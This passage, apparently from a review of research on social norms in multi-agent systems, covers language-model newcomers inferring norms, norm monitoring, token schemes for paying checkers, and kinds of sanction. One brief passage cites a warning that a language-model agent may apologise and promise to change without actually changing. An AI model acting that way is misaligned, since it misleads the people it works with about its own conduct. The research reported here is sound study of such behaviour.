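Modules that followed the norm more often also copied more of the habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. When the norm required a lightning bolt, one Theory of Mind module correctly concluded that every message must contain one, but it also concluded that every message must contain a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", which were only habits.

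Copying everything can be reasonable. If a new seller on the parts platform photographs its pumps against a white background because other sellers do, it loses almost nothing even if no norm requires it. Children also copy pointless actions, often because they think the actions are norms, but *Reading the Room* cites experiments in which they copied less when copying had a downside.

The experimenters therefore made copying take up space that the newcomer needed for its answer. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told it and its module about the limit, and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly all the modules, and with Gemma 4 31B both fell by more than half. The falls were especially large for the modules that had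 copied most before, so the experimenters concluded that these modules had kept copying despite the lost space.

Some of this copying follows from the instructions. Direct Edit's prompt includes an instruction to be consistent with the other agents' communication patterns, and writing sonnets is one such pattern. The Theory of Mind module pools the other agents' messages without clearly marking who wrote each one. This obscures authorship, which is one of the best clues that a habit belongs to only one agent.

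Sanctions also do little to help a newcomer tell norms from habits. Its rejected messages usually lack the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish" all at once, so the rejections don't show which omission the group is punishing. The newcomer could learn more by sending a message with all four and, once that gets a proper reply, leaving out one item at a time. Four such trials would show which item the group enforces. None of the four modules plans such trials, but the Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which try to attend to sanctions, copied somewhat less than Infer + Edit.

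### Why the two studies disagree

A similar test in *NormGym* had a more favourable result. The experimenters took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as always using the same door or pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which each forbade a particular door. On one of these, it took the other agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

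The two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | *NormGym* | *Reading the Room* |
|---|---|---|
| Models that infer the norm | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B |
| Agents with a given habit | All the others | One of the others |
| Sanction | A red cross just after the act | "No response." to a whole message |
| Violations by other agents | Visible | None |
| Evidence of being misled | Lower joint success, or a wrong guess | Any copying of a habit |

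GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the models in the debate study, which probably matters. But the better models in that study did not copy more selectively, and those that followed the norm more often also copied more. Greater ability alone therefore does not seem to be enough to make copying selective, at least up to the size of Gemma 4 31B.

The difference in sanctions is at least as plausible an explanation. In the grid world, a red cross appears immediately after a single move, so an observer has only that move and its circumstances to consider. In the debate, "No response." applies to a message of up to 200 words, and any feature of the message could be at fault. The newcomer in the grid world can also see other agents act with and without being sanctioned, whereas in the debate the only violations are its own.

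The grid-world result is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because it covers only norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered and measures copying indirectly. A newcomer that adopts a harmless pause can still reach its goals without a violation, whereas in the debate the same behaviour would count as copying. The models' ordinary guesses included many spurious rules, so a strong model may well pick up irrelevant habits without being penalised for them.

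The two tests had no models in common, so it is not yet clear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the sanctions. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate, or giving the debate's newcomer a reply that points to the offending sentence, would help separate the two explanations.

### Group chats and newer models

Knowing that there is a norm to find can make a large difference. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) showed each model a group chat in which the members followed an unstated norm two or three times, then had it write the next message. The norms included answering yes/no questions with only "yes" or "no", and never apologising for an obvious mistake. There were no sanctions.

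With an ordinary prompt, Claude Fable 5 complied with the norm in 47.4 per cent of the 38 scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36.8 per cent. When the experimenters added a hint that the conversation might contain a repeated local pattern or norm, without saying what it was, compliance rose to 81.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 84.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two models could evidently infer most of the norms but had not used the earlier messages to guide their own behaviour. GPT-5.5's compliance rose only from 34.2 to 36.8 per cent.

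This may help explain why the debate's memory-only newcomer failed, since its prompt never mentions a norm, but it cannot explain the failures in *NormGym*, where the model is prompted to infer one. The Gemini figures also need some caution, because one Gemini model judged the answers and another helped select the scenarios. A person checked 100 of the judgements and agreed with 85.

Neither of the two main studies included Claude Fable 5, and none of the studies described here included newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In the grid world, the strongest models scored far above the small ones, so later models may well do better. But the hint did not affect all models equally, so it isn't safe to assume that later models will improve in the same way.

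Some models do seem to learn norms by watching others in conversation. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) put models into live group chats. The other members, also played by a language model, followed a hidden norm and reacted when the newcomer broke it. The more examples of the norm Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen before their first violation, the smaller the share of their later actions that broke it (rank correlations of −0.33 and −0.24, respectively). Four open-weight models showed no such relation.

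This contrasts with the grid world, where models learned almost nothing from compliant behaviour. But a correlation is weaker evidence than a change in a stated guess, because a norm close to a model's usual way of speaking would produce both a later first violation and fewer violations afterwards. Models had strong speaking habits, and compliance across models was 99 per cent when the group used informal address and 64 per cent when it used formal address.

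Claude Opus 4.7 made some kind of repair after 84.3 per cent of sanctions, Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7 per cent, and the weakest model after 57.6 per cent. Across all six models, direct criticism led to a repair 80 per cent of the time, but mocking imitation did so only 61 per cent of the time. As in the debate, newcomers learn more easily when they are told what they did wrong than when they have to work it out.

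### Whether the tests assume too much

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) criticises how researchers usually study norms in language models. Some researchers look for human abilities, such as reasoning about others' beliefs, and would miss norms that arise in other ways. Others build a norm-handling mechanism into the agent and so study their own design. In many experiments, researchers also supply the stake, meaning whatever an agent acts as if it cares about, by telling the agent what it will gain or lose.

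One proposed method is to study the behaviour of a whole group first and its causes afterwards. A researcher checks whether conduct becomes more uniform, then removes the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another to see whether the pattern disappears. Finally, the researcher runs the system many times under similar conditions. If different groups settle on different patterns, the pattern is a norm. If every group settles on the same one, the structure of the situation probably forced it on them.

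In one of their examples, 24 language-model agents play a game in which they meet in pairs and each pick one of ten names. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each group settles on a shared name, and different groups can settle on different names, so the result counts as a norm. But the experimenters supplied the points, so the game is little evidence of what these models would care about without them. The result may also stop counting as a norm in larger groups, because in follow-up simulations with two words to choose from, every population above a certain size that reached agreement chose the same word.

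Parts of this criticism apply to the two main studies. The other agents in the grid world follow a script, and those in the debate have the norm in their instructions. Both experiments therefore test whether a newcomer can learn an existing norm, not whether a group of such models would create or maintain its own. The Theory of Mind module also assumes a human way of learning norms.

The criticism applies less strongly to the grid world's joint success score. That score counts goals and violations and requires no assumption about what goes on inside the agent, so it can also be used to test a reinforcement learner that never states a belief.

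The point about stakes matters more for real open systems. In *NormGym*, the newcomer's prompt specifies a 20-point penalty for each violation. Anagnou and Salge contrast this with a purchasing agent that is instructed to "get a good deal" and also tries to help the supplier's agent, with no score for either. Whether such an agent would treat a supplier's disapproval as a reason to change depends on its training and on how it interprets its instructions.

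The group chats in *SCENE* come closer to that situation, because the newcomer has no assigned goal and no points to lose. The stronger models still usually responded to criticism. This fits the idea that training gives models a tendency to act as if acceptance mattered to them, which Anagnou and Salge call an emulated stake. But Jacniacki and Bilski count an apology as a repair, and Anagnou and Salge warn that a language-model agent may apologise and promise to change without changing. A seller that apologises for every false description and then posts another has not learned the norm in a way that helps its buyers.

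## Detecting violations and paying for the monitoring

Buyers can find out whether an apologetic seller has changed only by checking what it sells next. To detect a violation, an agent has to observe an act, work out whether a norm covers it, and establish that it broke the norm. A buyer that opens a crate and finds scratched bolts on a pump has made an observation, but it still has to decide whether the platform's definition of "new" rules out scratched bolts, and whether the seller sent a used pump or the carrier damaged a new one.

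An agent can get stuck at any of these steps. Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, in *Monitoring norms*, describe monitors that can return "inconclusive" as well as "compliance" or "violation". They note that a norm may be unverifiable because nobody can observe the relevant act, or because checking it would take too much computation. Proving a violation may also not settle who is to blame. If a supplier sold the seller a used pump as new, the seller broke the norm but the supplier may be to blame. Dastani and colleagues also found that most designs for systems with norms include a monitor, but that it is seldom implemented.

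### Reconstructing acts that nobody observed

A monitor that observes only some actions can sometimes work out the others. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) gives the example of three robots that move between six offices through corridors, some of which have cameras. A norm forbids a robot to enter an office that another robot occupies. Robots 1, 2 and 3 start in offices A, D and E. In the first round, robot 1 moves to B while robots 2 and 3 move into A. Robots 2 and 3 both break the norm, because robot 1 was in A when the round began. But the cameras cover only robot 1's move, so a monitor that relies on them alone detects neither violation.

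In the next round, a camera shows robot 3 leaving A. Robot 3 must therefore have entered A in the first round, so the monitor can infer which forbidden move it made. The monitor never determines where robot 2 went, but robot 2 could only have moved from D to A or E. Both were occupied, so it broke the norm either way. Criado and Such call robot 3's violation "identified" and robot 2's "discovered".

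They offer two ways to automate this reasoning. Full reconstruction lists every combination of unseen moves that fits what the monitor knows about the robots' positions before and after the round. It accepts only the moves that appear in every combination. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so this works only in small systems. Approximate reconstruction lists each unseen robot's possible moves separately. If a robot had only one possible move, the monitor concludes that the robot made it, which may narrow down what the others did. If a robot had several possible moves and the norm forbids them all, the monitor reports a discovered violation.

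The same reasoning could work on the parts platform. If a seller's purchase records show that it has bought only refurbished pumps, a buyer can tell that its offer of a "new" pump is false without knowing which pump is in the crate.

Criado and Such simulated up to 250 robots moving at random among up to 500 offices. This table gives the percentage of violations that each method detected:

| Corridors with cameras | Cameras alone | Approximate: identified | Approximate: discovered |
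|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 | 9 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 | 12 |
| 60% | 55 | 71 | 10 |
| 80% | 78 | 91 | 4 |

In buildings small enough for full reconstruction, with cameras in 40 per cent of corridors, the full method detected 68 per cent of violations and cameras alone detected 32 per cent. The approximate method did about as well as the full method, identifying 67 per cent and discovering another 5 per cent. In a more complicated simulation, with several norms and interdependent actions, full reconstruction detected 18 per cent more than the approximate method on average.

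Reconstruction helps most when agents have few choices. When there were only as many one-way corridors as offices, the approximate method identified 98 per cent of violations, compared with 51 per cent for cameras alone. When corridors connected every office to every other, it identified 49 per cent and discovered 7 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for cameras alone. A seller usually has many possible explanations for a scratched bolt, so the benefit on the parts platform would probably be closer to the second case.

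The method reports only violations that must have happened, given its model of the world. That model assumes that every action has a predictable result and only the agents' actions change the world. If a cleaner had carried robot 3 into A, the monitor would wrongly report a violation by the robot.

Failures to act are harder to prove. One known move can establish that a robot broke a prohibition, but Criado and Such's monitor reports a broken obligation only when every agent's action is known. Similarly, a buyer whose pump has not arrived can't be sure the seller broke an obligation, because the seller may have shipped it on time.

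An operator could also install more cameras, if it can afford them. Criado's *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a monitor that chooses which sources of observation to use, based on their cost and how much they help it check the norms. In simulations, it detected more violations than other methods that run in reasonable time, and slightly fewer than optimal methods, which take too long to run.

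### Language models as judges of stories and pictures

Reconstruction requires somebody to write the norms and possible actions in logic. A language model can work from ordinary descriptions or pictures instead. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested five models that accept both text and images on five everyday norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person.

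Each norm had six stories. In two, somebody complied, with or without praise. In three, somebody violated the norm and got no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last, a bystander scolded both the violator and the people who had let the violation pass. Each of the 30 stories was about 100 words long and also had a four-panel comic-strip version. The models answered eight questions about each version, including what the norm was, whom it applied to and whether anybody broke it.

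On average, the models answered 95.3 per cent of the questions correctly for text and 83.6 per cent for comic strips. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75 and 92.5 per cent (3 and 18 mistakes, each out of 240 answers). Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92 and 76.7 per cent. For the comic strips, each model first had to write out the story shown, so a mistake about what happened could lead to a wrong answer about the norm.

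These averages overstate the models' ability, because a model that always answered "no" would get 69 per cent of the yes/no questions right. The stories about punishing people who failed to punish were the hardest, with a median accuracy of 75 per cent, compared with 95.8 per cent for ordinary violations and 90.6 per cent for compliance. This matters because a norm to punish works only if agents can recognise a failure to punish.

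Two of the researchers set the correct answers, though two outsiders each checked the answers for one norm and agreed with at least 95.8 per cent of them. GPT-4o also wrote the stories and drew the comics, which might have given it an advantage. To test this, Chowdhury and colleagues had a different image model draw the littering stories, and GPT-4o still did best.

The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well make fewer mistakes. But the test is also easier than the same task in a market, because a written story already describes what happened and the five norms are familiar from training text. A model judging offers on the parts platform would have to know whether this platform counts an unopened return as new, and might have to recognise a repainted pump from a photograph the seller chose.

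### Paying agents to check

Checking also takes effort, and each agent would rather leave it to the others. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern et al., 2016) proposes a way to pay for it without fines or charges to the operator. Its example is a website where agents submit posts and norms forbid certain content, such as copyrighted images. Another agent can check a post before it appears. A check always catches a violation, and the site then discards the post. An author gains a utility of 1 from publishing a post, and an agent that checks one loses $\alpha$, which is less than 1.

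Checkers are paid in tokens, whose only use is to submit posts, at one token each. Suppose first that violations are accidental and that a share $b$ of all posts is bad. A checker earns $1/b$ tokens for finding a bad post and nothing otherwise. With $b = 0.1$, the reward is ten tokens and one check in ten earns it, so a check earns one token on average. That token buys a post worth 0.9 on average, because the site discards one post in ten. If a check costs 0.2, checking is therefore worthwhile for a patient agent.

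Agents volunteer to check posts when they have fewer than $k$ tokens, and the site picks one volunteer at random. With $k = 5$, an agent with four tokens volunteers. If it finds a bad post, its balance rises to 14 tokens, and it stops volunteering until the balance falls below five again.

The author's token goes to an agent picked at random, and another random agent with at least ten tokens pays the checker's reward. Charging a bystander is fair on average in this model because everyone violates equally often by accident, so each agent pays as much as it would if violators paid. The arrangement also keeps the number of tokens constant. If the site collected the fees and paid the rewards itself, a long run of good posts would leave authors without enough tokens to post, and a long run of bad ones would give agents so many tokens that nobody would need to check.

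Alechina and colleagues prove that, in a large system whose agents care enough about the future, there is a threshold $k$ such that, if everyone uses it, no single agent can gain more than a negligible amount by doing something else. At least one agent then checks each post, so no bad post appears.

The proof depends on how tokens spread through a large population. The shares of agents with no tokens, one token, two tokens and so on settle near one distribution, because far more arrangements of the tokens produce it than any other. An agent can therefore predict how many rivals will volunteer and how long it may wait to earn its next token. The more rivals it expects, the earlier it should start volunteering, so its best threshold rises with everyone else's, and at some level the two are equal.

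However, the same rules also allow a threshold of zero, at which no agent checks anything and none gains by being the first to start checking. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the operator announce the threshold it wants agents to use.

Checking every post is also worthwhile only if violations do enough harm. If each accidental violation does harm $C$ to the system, checking increases total welfare when $C > (b + \alpha)/b$. With $b = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the harm must exceed three times what a post is worth to its author. If only one post in a hundred is bad, it must exceed 21 times that value.

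### Why some deliberate violations remain

Authors may also violate norms on purpose. Alechina and colleagues prove that perfect enforcement is impossible in equilibrium when an undetected bad post is worth $\kappa > 1$ to its author. If checkers caught every bad post, authors would gain nothing from submitting them and would submit only good ones. But checkers earn tokens only by finding bad posts, so they would stop checking. Authors could then safely submit bad posts again.

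The system can still make violations unprofitable by checking some posts at random. If it checks with probability $q$, a bad post is worth $\kappa$ when nobody checks it and nothing otherwise. A good post is always worth 1. The two are equally attractive when

$$(1 - q)\kappa = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

If $\kappa = 2$, the system has to check half of all posts, and if $\kappa = 4$, three-quarters. For a seller that earns 3 from an honest offer and 7 from a false one, $\kappa$ is 7/3, so the platform would have to check about 57 per cent of offers. The system must decide whether to check a post only after its author submits it. Otherwise, authors would submit bad posts whenever they knew that nobody would check.

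At this rate authors do equally well with good and bad posts, so nothing yet determines how many bad ones they submit. The reward for checkers depends on that number. The operator therefore chooses a small share of bad posts that it can tolerate, $\beta^*$, and sets the reward at $1/\beta^*$ tokens. It then tracks the actual share, $\beta$, and checks each post with probability

$$1 - \frac{\beta^*}{\beta\kappa}$$

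Suppose that $\kappa = 2$ and the operator sets a target of 2 per cent bad posts. The reward is then 50 tokens. If 4 per cent of posts are bad, the system checks 75 per cent of all posts, and bad posts are no longer worthwhile. If only 1 per cent are bad, it stops checking, and bad posts become attractive again. At the target, it checks half of all posts and so catches half of the bad ones. The other half, about 1 per cent of all posts, appear undetected.

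In theory, the operator can make this share arbitrarily small but not zero, because checkers need something to find. A very low target makes rewards rare and large. At 0.1 per cent, a checker would earn 1,000 tokens for finding a bad post. In a system of 1,000 agents with 2,000 tokens between them, at most two agents could afford to pay that. The operator would need to increase the supply of tokens or divide the payment among many agents.

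This equilibrium is also weaker than the one for accidental violations. An author that gains equally from good and bad posts has no reason to submit bad ones exactly 2 per cent of the time. The changing rate of checks pushes the overall share of bad posts towards the target only if each author responds to the changes.

### Simulations and collusion

The theorems apply to sufficiently large systems, so Alechina and colleagues simulated how tokens spread in smaller ones. They set $b$ at 0.2, the threshold at five and the average holding at two tokens, then measured the Euclidean distance between the simulated distribution and the one the theory predicts. Over a million rounds, the distance stayed below 0.005 with 1,000 agents and below 0.05 with 100. Even when every agent started with either no tokens or close to the maximum, the distribution came near the predicted one after about five rounds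 per agent.

The experimenters also tried taking one token from each of five agents instead of five tokens from one. This left more agents with no tokens, but it spared agents sudden large losses, and the distribution was just as stable. The simulated agents used the threshold because the experimenters programmed them to. The results therefore support the claim that the token supply is stable, but they do not show whether self-interested agents would choose to check, or how deliberate violators would behave.

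Agents might also collude. One could submit a bad post on purpose so that a partner could find it and collect the reward. But the system picks both the checker and the payer at random, so the partners are as likely to pay the reward as to collect it. They therefore gain nothing on average, however many of them there are.

Partners could instead approve each other's bad posts. In *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) calculate that if $m$ of the $n$ agents collude, a member's post is checked by another member with probability $(m-1)/n$. In a system of 1,000 agents, this is 1 per cent for a group of 11, which slightly more frequent checks can offset, and 10 per cent for a group of 101. With the larger group, the system could require three checkers to agree that a post is good, since the chance that all three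 belong to the group is only about 0.1 per cent.

To prevent agents from lying about their balances, every agent keeps a record of everyone's tokens, and the system stops if the records disagree. No group can profit from a lie that stops the system, but a single malicious agent could still shut it down. Alechina and colleagues propose using Byzantine agreement, a family of methods that let computers agree on a record even when some of them lie. Without cryptography, these methods work as long as fewer than a third of the agents are malicious.

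Newcomers start with no tokens, so they must either wait for a random payment from an author or earn their first token by checking other agents' posts. A newcomer may therefore have to judge whether posts violate norms it has not yet learned.

### Where the scheme's assumptions fail

The token scheme assumes that any agent can check a post objectively, that signatures reliably show who submitted it, and that a checker can prove a violation to everyone else with almost no effort. These assumptions are reasonable for some norms on the parts platform. For example, if a norm forbids sellers from putting telephone numbers in their offers, any agent can read an offer, find the number and point to it.

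The scheme cannot enforce the norm against false descriptions, because a randomly picked checker cannot inspect the pump, and by the time the buyer can, it is too late to discard the offer. The scheme also covers only norms that forbid a single action or its result, not conditional norms about a sequence of actions, such as the duty to ship within two days of payment.

A checker that sometimes misses violations causes less trouble. If it catches a bad post with probability $\rho$, the system has to check a share $q$ of posts such that $q\rho = 1 - 1/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 2$ and a checker that catches 80 per cent of bad posts, the system has to check 62.5 per cent of posts, rather than the 50 per cent needed with a perfect checker. If the checker catches fewer than half of bad posts at the same $\kappa$, even checking every post will not deter authors. Condemning good posts by mistake also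 weakens deterrence, as mistaken fines do.

A trustworthy signature proves that a seller advertised a pump as new, but not that the pump in the crate was new when it left the warehouse. Somebody may have swapped it on the way. A buyer's photograph of a worn pump is also weak proof, since it might show a different pump. The token scheme doesn't need anyone to check the agents that monitor others, because proof is easy to obtain. If agents had to take a buyer's word, a reward for reporting violations would also reward false reports.

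*Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) extends the scheme to places such as Wikipedia, where members may legitimately disagree about borderline cases. It combines tokens with peer prediction, which rewards agents according to how their judgements compare with other agents'. A violation is then whatever most of the community would consider unacceptable. This suits a dispute over whether "as new" fairly describes a refurbished pump, because the answer depends on what members accept. It is less useful when the dispute is about a fact that most members cannot observe. Ten agents that look at a photograph of a repainted pump may all judge it to be new, and a scheme that rewards agreement would reward them, while the buyer that opened the crate would be the only one to disagree.

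## How agents sanction each other, and whether the practice lasts

Suppose the buyer that opened the crate is sure the pump is used and the seller is to blame. It can demand its money back, warn other buyers, stop ordering from the seller, or let the matter pass. Its choice affects more than this sale, because the seller and anyone else who hears of it will learn something about what happens to sellers that lie.

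### Kinds of sanction

A material sanction takes something of value from the target, for example through a fine or a refund. A reputational sanction changes what others believe about the target, so that they treat it differently later. Exclusion cuts the target off from trade, temporarily or permanently. A reward goes to an agent that complied, for example when a buyer pays an honest seller early or praises it to others.

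These kinds overlap, since a bad report amounts to exclusion if enough buyers act on it. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, therefore describe each sanction by six features: its purpose, whether a recognised authority issues it, whether it is a reward or a penalty, whether agents apply it to themselves or to others, whether it affects the target directly, and whether the target is likely to notice. On the parts platform, four of these features would look like this:

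| Response | Purpose | Issuer | Effect on the seller | Does the seller notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator fines the seller | Punishment | Authority | Direct | Yes |
| The operator suspends the seller for 30 days | Incapacitation | Authority | Direct | Yes |
| A buyer tells the seller how to grade its pumps | Guidance | Member | Direct | Yes |
| A buyer warns other buyers | Punishment | Member | Through others | Probably not |
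| A buyer praises an honest seller to others | Reward | Member | Through others | Probably not |

Incapacitation resembles regimentation, but it makes the violation impossible only for a limited period. Another purpose is enablement, which gives an agent the opportunity or means to comply. For example, a buyer could lend a seller the equipment to test its pumps.

A buyer may prefer a sanction that the seller does not notice, even though the seller cannot easily learn from it. Nardin and colleagues point out that such a sanction can protect the punisher from retaliation, which matters to a small buyer with only one supplier.

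Nardin and colleagues count a reaction to a violation as a sanction only if its main aim is to promote compliance. If a worn pump leaks over the seller's other stock, the seller suffers from its violation, but nobody has sanctioned the seller. The definition is harder to apply to trust. Nardin and colleagues count a loss of trust as a punishment, but a buyer may lose trust in a seller simply because it expects to be cheated again, without aiming to improve anyone's conduct.

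### One violation, five tasks

Nardin and colleagues divide sanctioning into five roles: detector, evaluator, executor, controller and legislator. One agent can fill all five, or several can share them. The agents use two stores of information. *De Jure* holds the norms, the possible sanctions and the links between them. *De Facto* records the sanctions that agents have applied and their outcomes.

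The buyer acts as the detector when it opens the crate. It checks what it sees against the norms in De Jure, finds that the norm against false descriptions covers the offer, and records a violation.

As evaluator, the buyer then looks up the sanctions linked to that norm. Suppose these are a demand for a refund, a public warning and a month's refusal to trade. The buyer can choose one, several or none of them. It may consider how serious the violation was, what caused it, how the seller has behaved before, and how well each sanction has worked.

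Two evaluators can reasonably disagree about the same violation. In an example from Nardin and colleagues, three neighbours with solar panels agree to sell their spare electricity together. A broker will pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour if they supply more than 1,000 in a month and 2 cents if they don't. Each promises at least 350. Mary neglects to service her panel and it fails, so if John and Joseph supply 350 each, they get $7 each instead of $17.50. John has had good experiences with Mary and treats the failure as an exception. Joseph has no experience with her, so he looks at how others usually respond to such failures, and tells people that she is an unreliable partner.

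The executor carries out the sanction. A buyer can refuse to trade on its own, but only the operator can close an account, so a buyer that wants an account closed has to persuade the operator. The executor may also decline. *Gavel*, a software framework that de Lima, Nardin and Sichman built on the five tasks, lists lack of resources and personal interest as reasons. For example, an operator that earns a commission on every sale has an interest in keeping the account open.

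The controller finds out whether the sanction worked. The buyer, or another agent, watches the seller's next offers and adds the result to De Facto, where de Lima and colleagues allow a score from −1 to 1. In the solar example, Joseph checks whether his warnings have stopped others from joining Mary, and raises his estimate of the sanction if they have. This measures how much the sanction hurt her, but to know whether it promoted compliance, he would have to check whether she now services her panel.

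The legislator changes De Jure in response to what has happened. It can replace a fine that nobody imposes, or one that sellers pay while they carry on lying. Where the two stores contradict each other, the legislator can see that practice has drifted from the rules.

Few systems implement all five tasks. The game that de Lima and colleagues used to test their framework has no legislator, and the yoghurt plant that Yan and colleagues programmed in NPL(s) has neither a legislator nor a controller. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, automate the legislator's task with a mechanism that revises norms by altering their sanctions while the system runs, because designers cannot easily specify norms that will achieve a system's objectives in every situation. In an open system, somebody must also decide who may run such a mechanism,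 since a seller that controlled it could abolish its own fines.

### Why one fixed penalty suits few agents

A fixed penalty is simple to announce and apply, but agents differ in what it takes to deter them. *Efficient Norm Emergence through Experiential Dynamic Punishment* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a file-sharing network that blocks any member for 30 minutes if it downloads files without sharing them. If 10 minutes would have been enough to deter some members, the network loses 20 minutes of their contributions each time it blocks them. Other members gain more by not sharing than they lose from a 30-minute block, so they carry on.

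Their alternative is to calculate each penalty from the offender's record. Let $n_d$ be the number of violations by an agent that the punisher remembers, $n_c$ the number of times the agent complied, and $u$ a basic unit of punishment. The penalty is

$$\frac{n_d}{n_d + n_c} \times n_d \times u$$

The fraction is the agent's rate of violation, and the second factor gives repeated offences more weight. With $u = 9$, a seller that has lied once in ten sales receives a penalty of 0.9, while one that has lied ten times in a hundred receives 9, although both lie at the same rate. A seller that lied in all of its last ten sales receives 90. The punisher remembers only a limited number of recent interactions, so penalties soon fall for a seller that reforms.

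The formula punishes newcomers more harshly than agents with good records. If the count includes the current violation, a seller that lies in its first sale receives a penalty of 9, ten times the penalty for the same lie after nine honest sales. A newcomer that broke the norm out of ignorance would receive the heaviest penalty.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 simulated agents in a network where a few agents, the hubs, had very many neighbours and most had few. Agents could observe and punish only their neighbours. When an agent violated the norm, it gained 3 and every other agent lost 1. An agent lost 2 each time it punished another. Agents could also punish a neighbour for failing to punish a violation. Each agent had a probability of violating the norm (boldness) and a probability of punishing (vengefulness), which started at random values and changed as the agent learned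 which choices gained it more.

With a fixed penalty of 9, boldness fell almost to zero, but average vengefulness settled between 0.4 and 0.7 depending on the run, so many violations would have gone unpunished. With penalties based on records and a unit of 9, average vengefulness settled between 0.7 and 0.9. When the experimenters cut the unit to 1, agents still learned to comply and to punish, though more slowly, whereas a fixed penalty of 1 failed to establish the norm.

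Penalties varied widely between agents. With a unit of 9, the penalty on one bold agent with few neighbours rose to about 54 before it stopped violating, while the penalty on a bold hub peaked at about 23 because many neighbours punished it at once. Penalties for failing to punish went as high as 180. An agent loses 2 each time it punishes, so a hub surrounded by violators needs strong pressure to keep punishing. Most penalties were still below 9, and agents quickly reduced the high ones once the target complied.

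This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from fitting the penalty to the agent and how much from the freedom to impose a very large one. The runs with a unit of 1 are better evidence for fitting, because the penalty for an ordinary violation never went above 12, though penalties for failing to punish still reached about 60. The fixed penalty of 1 was also a weak baseline, since an agent with two neighbours would lose at most 2 for a violation that gained it 3.

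The formula also lets neighbours who have seen the same conduct calculate the same penalty without consulting each other. On the parts platform, however, buyers would rarely have seen the same conduct, because each opens only its own crates. One buyer might remember three lies and another none, so they would impose quite different penalties on the seller for the same act.

### Penalties that state the norm

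According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), sanctions influence behaviour largely by signalling to everyone who sees or hears about them what is normative. The paper contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where rewards and punishments are numbers that enter an agent's own calculation and mean nothing to anyone else.

Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, tried to separate the two effects by comparing a bare penalty with one that carries a message that the act broke a norm. They call only the second a sanction. Their simulated agents met in pairs and chose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators earned 3 each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a defector that met a cooperator earned 5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Cooperators could then penalise defectors.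 A penalty of 3 reduces the defector's 5 to 2, which is 1 less than it would have earned by cooperating. A penalty of 5 leaves it with nothing.

Both methods made defection much less attractive when the penalty was higher. When it was lower, the population came to cooperate only if the penalty came with a message and at least ten agents knew the norm at the start.

They also let agents adjust the penalty. If defection was above a tolerated level and had not fallen since the previous step, agents raised the penalty by 0.1. Otherwise they lowered it by the same amount. The following averages are for one step of the simulation:

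| Type of penalty | Penalties imposed | Loss from each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare, fixed | 4.87 | 5.00 | 24.37 |
| Bare, adjusted | 2.11 | 5.16 | 10.92 |
| With message, fixed | 1.59 | 5.00 | 7.93 |
| With message, adjusted | 1.16 | 3.70 | 4.30 |

Adjusting the penalty reduced total losses by 55 per cent when the penalty came without a message and by 46 per cent when it came with one. A fixed penalty with a message reduced losses more than an adjusted penalty without one.

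Penalties without messages also led to cycles when punishers adjusted them. When most agents cooperated, punishers lowered the penalty until agents could again gain more by defecting. Defectors then multiplied, punishers raised the penalty, and the cycle restarted. Agents that had received messages changed their behaviour more slowly because they also considered the norm.

The advantage of messages depends on how the experimenters built the agents. Each agent keeps a score for how important the norm seems in its group, and a higher score makes it more likely to cooperate. A penalty with a message adds three times as much to this score as a bare one (0.99 against 0.33), and an unpunished defection counts against it (−0.66). Villatoro and colleagues tuned these weights with data from joint research with experimental economists on how people and virtual agents interact. But the simulation cannot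 show that an agent built by a stranger would respond to the message, and a seller programmed to weigh only profit would treat both kinds of penalty alike.

In a test that more closely resembles an open system, a group of new defectors joined after 5,000 steps. Cooperation stayed high in the population that used messages when up to 200 defectors joined, but it collapsed in the population that used bare penalties when 100 joined. This difference also follows partly from the design. Agents that impose bare penalties become less willing to punish as the number of defectors rises, so they stop punishing just as the newcomers arrive. Agents that send messages base how often they punish on the importance they attach to the norm, and that importance changes slowly.

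A message may also be more convincing when it comes from several agents. In *Distributed Punishment as a Norm-Signalling Tool*, Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues hypothesise that punishment shared among peers works better than punishment by one. A seller could dismiss one angry buyer as unreasonable, but would find it harder to dismiss five who object to the same word in its offers.

### Matching the sanction to the offender

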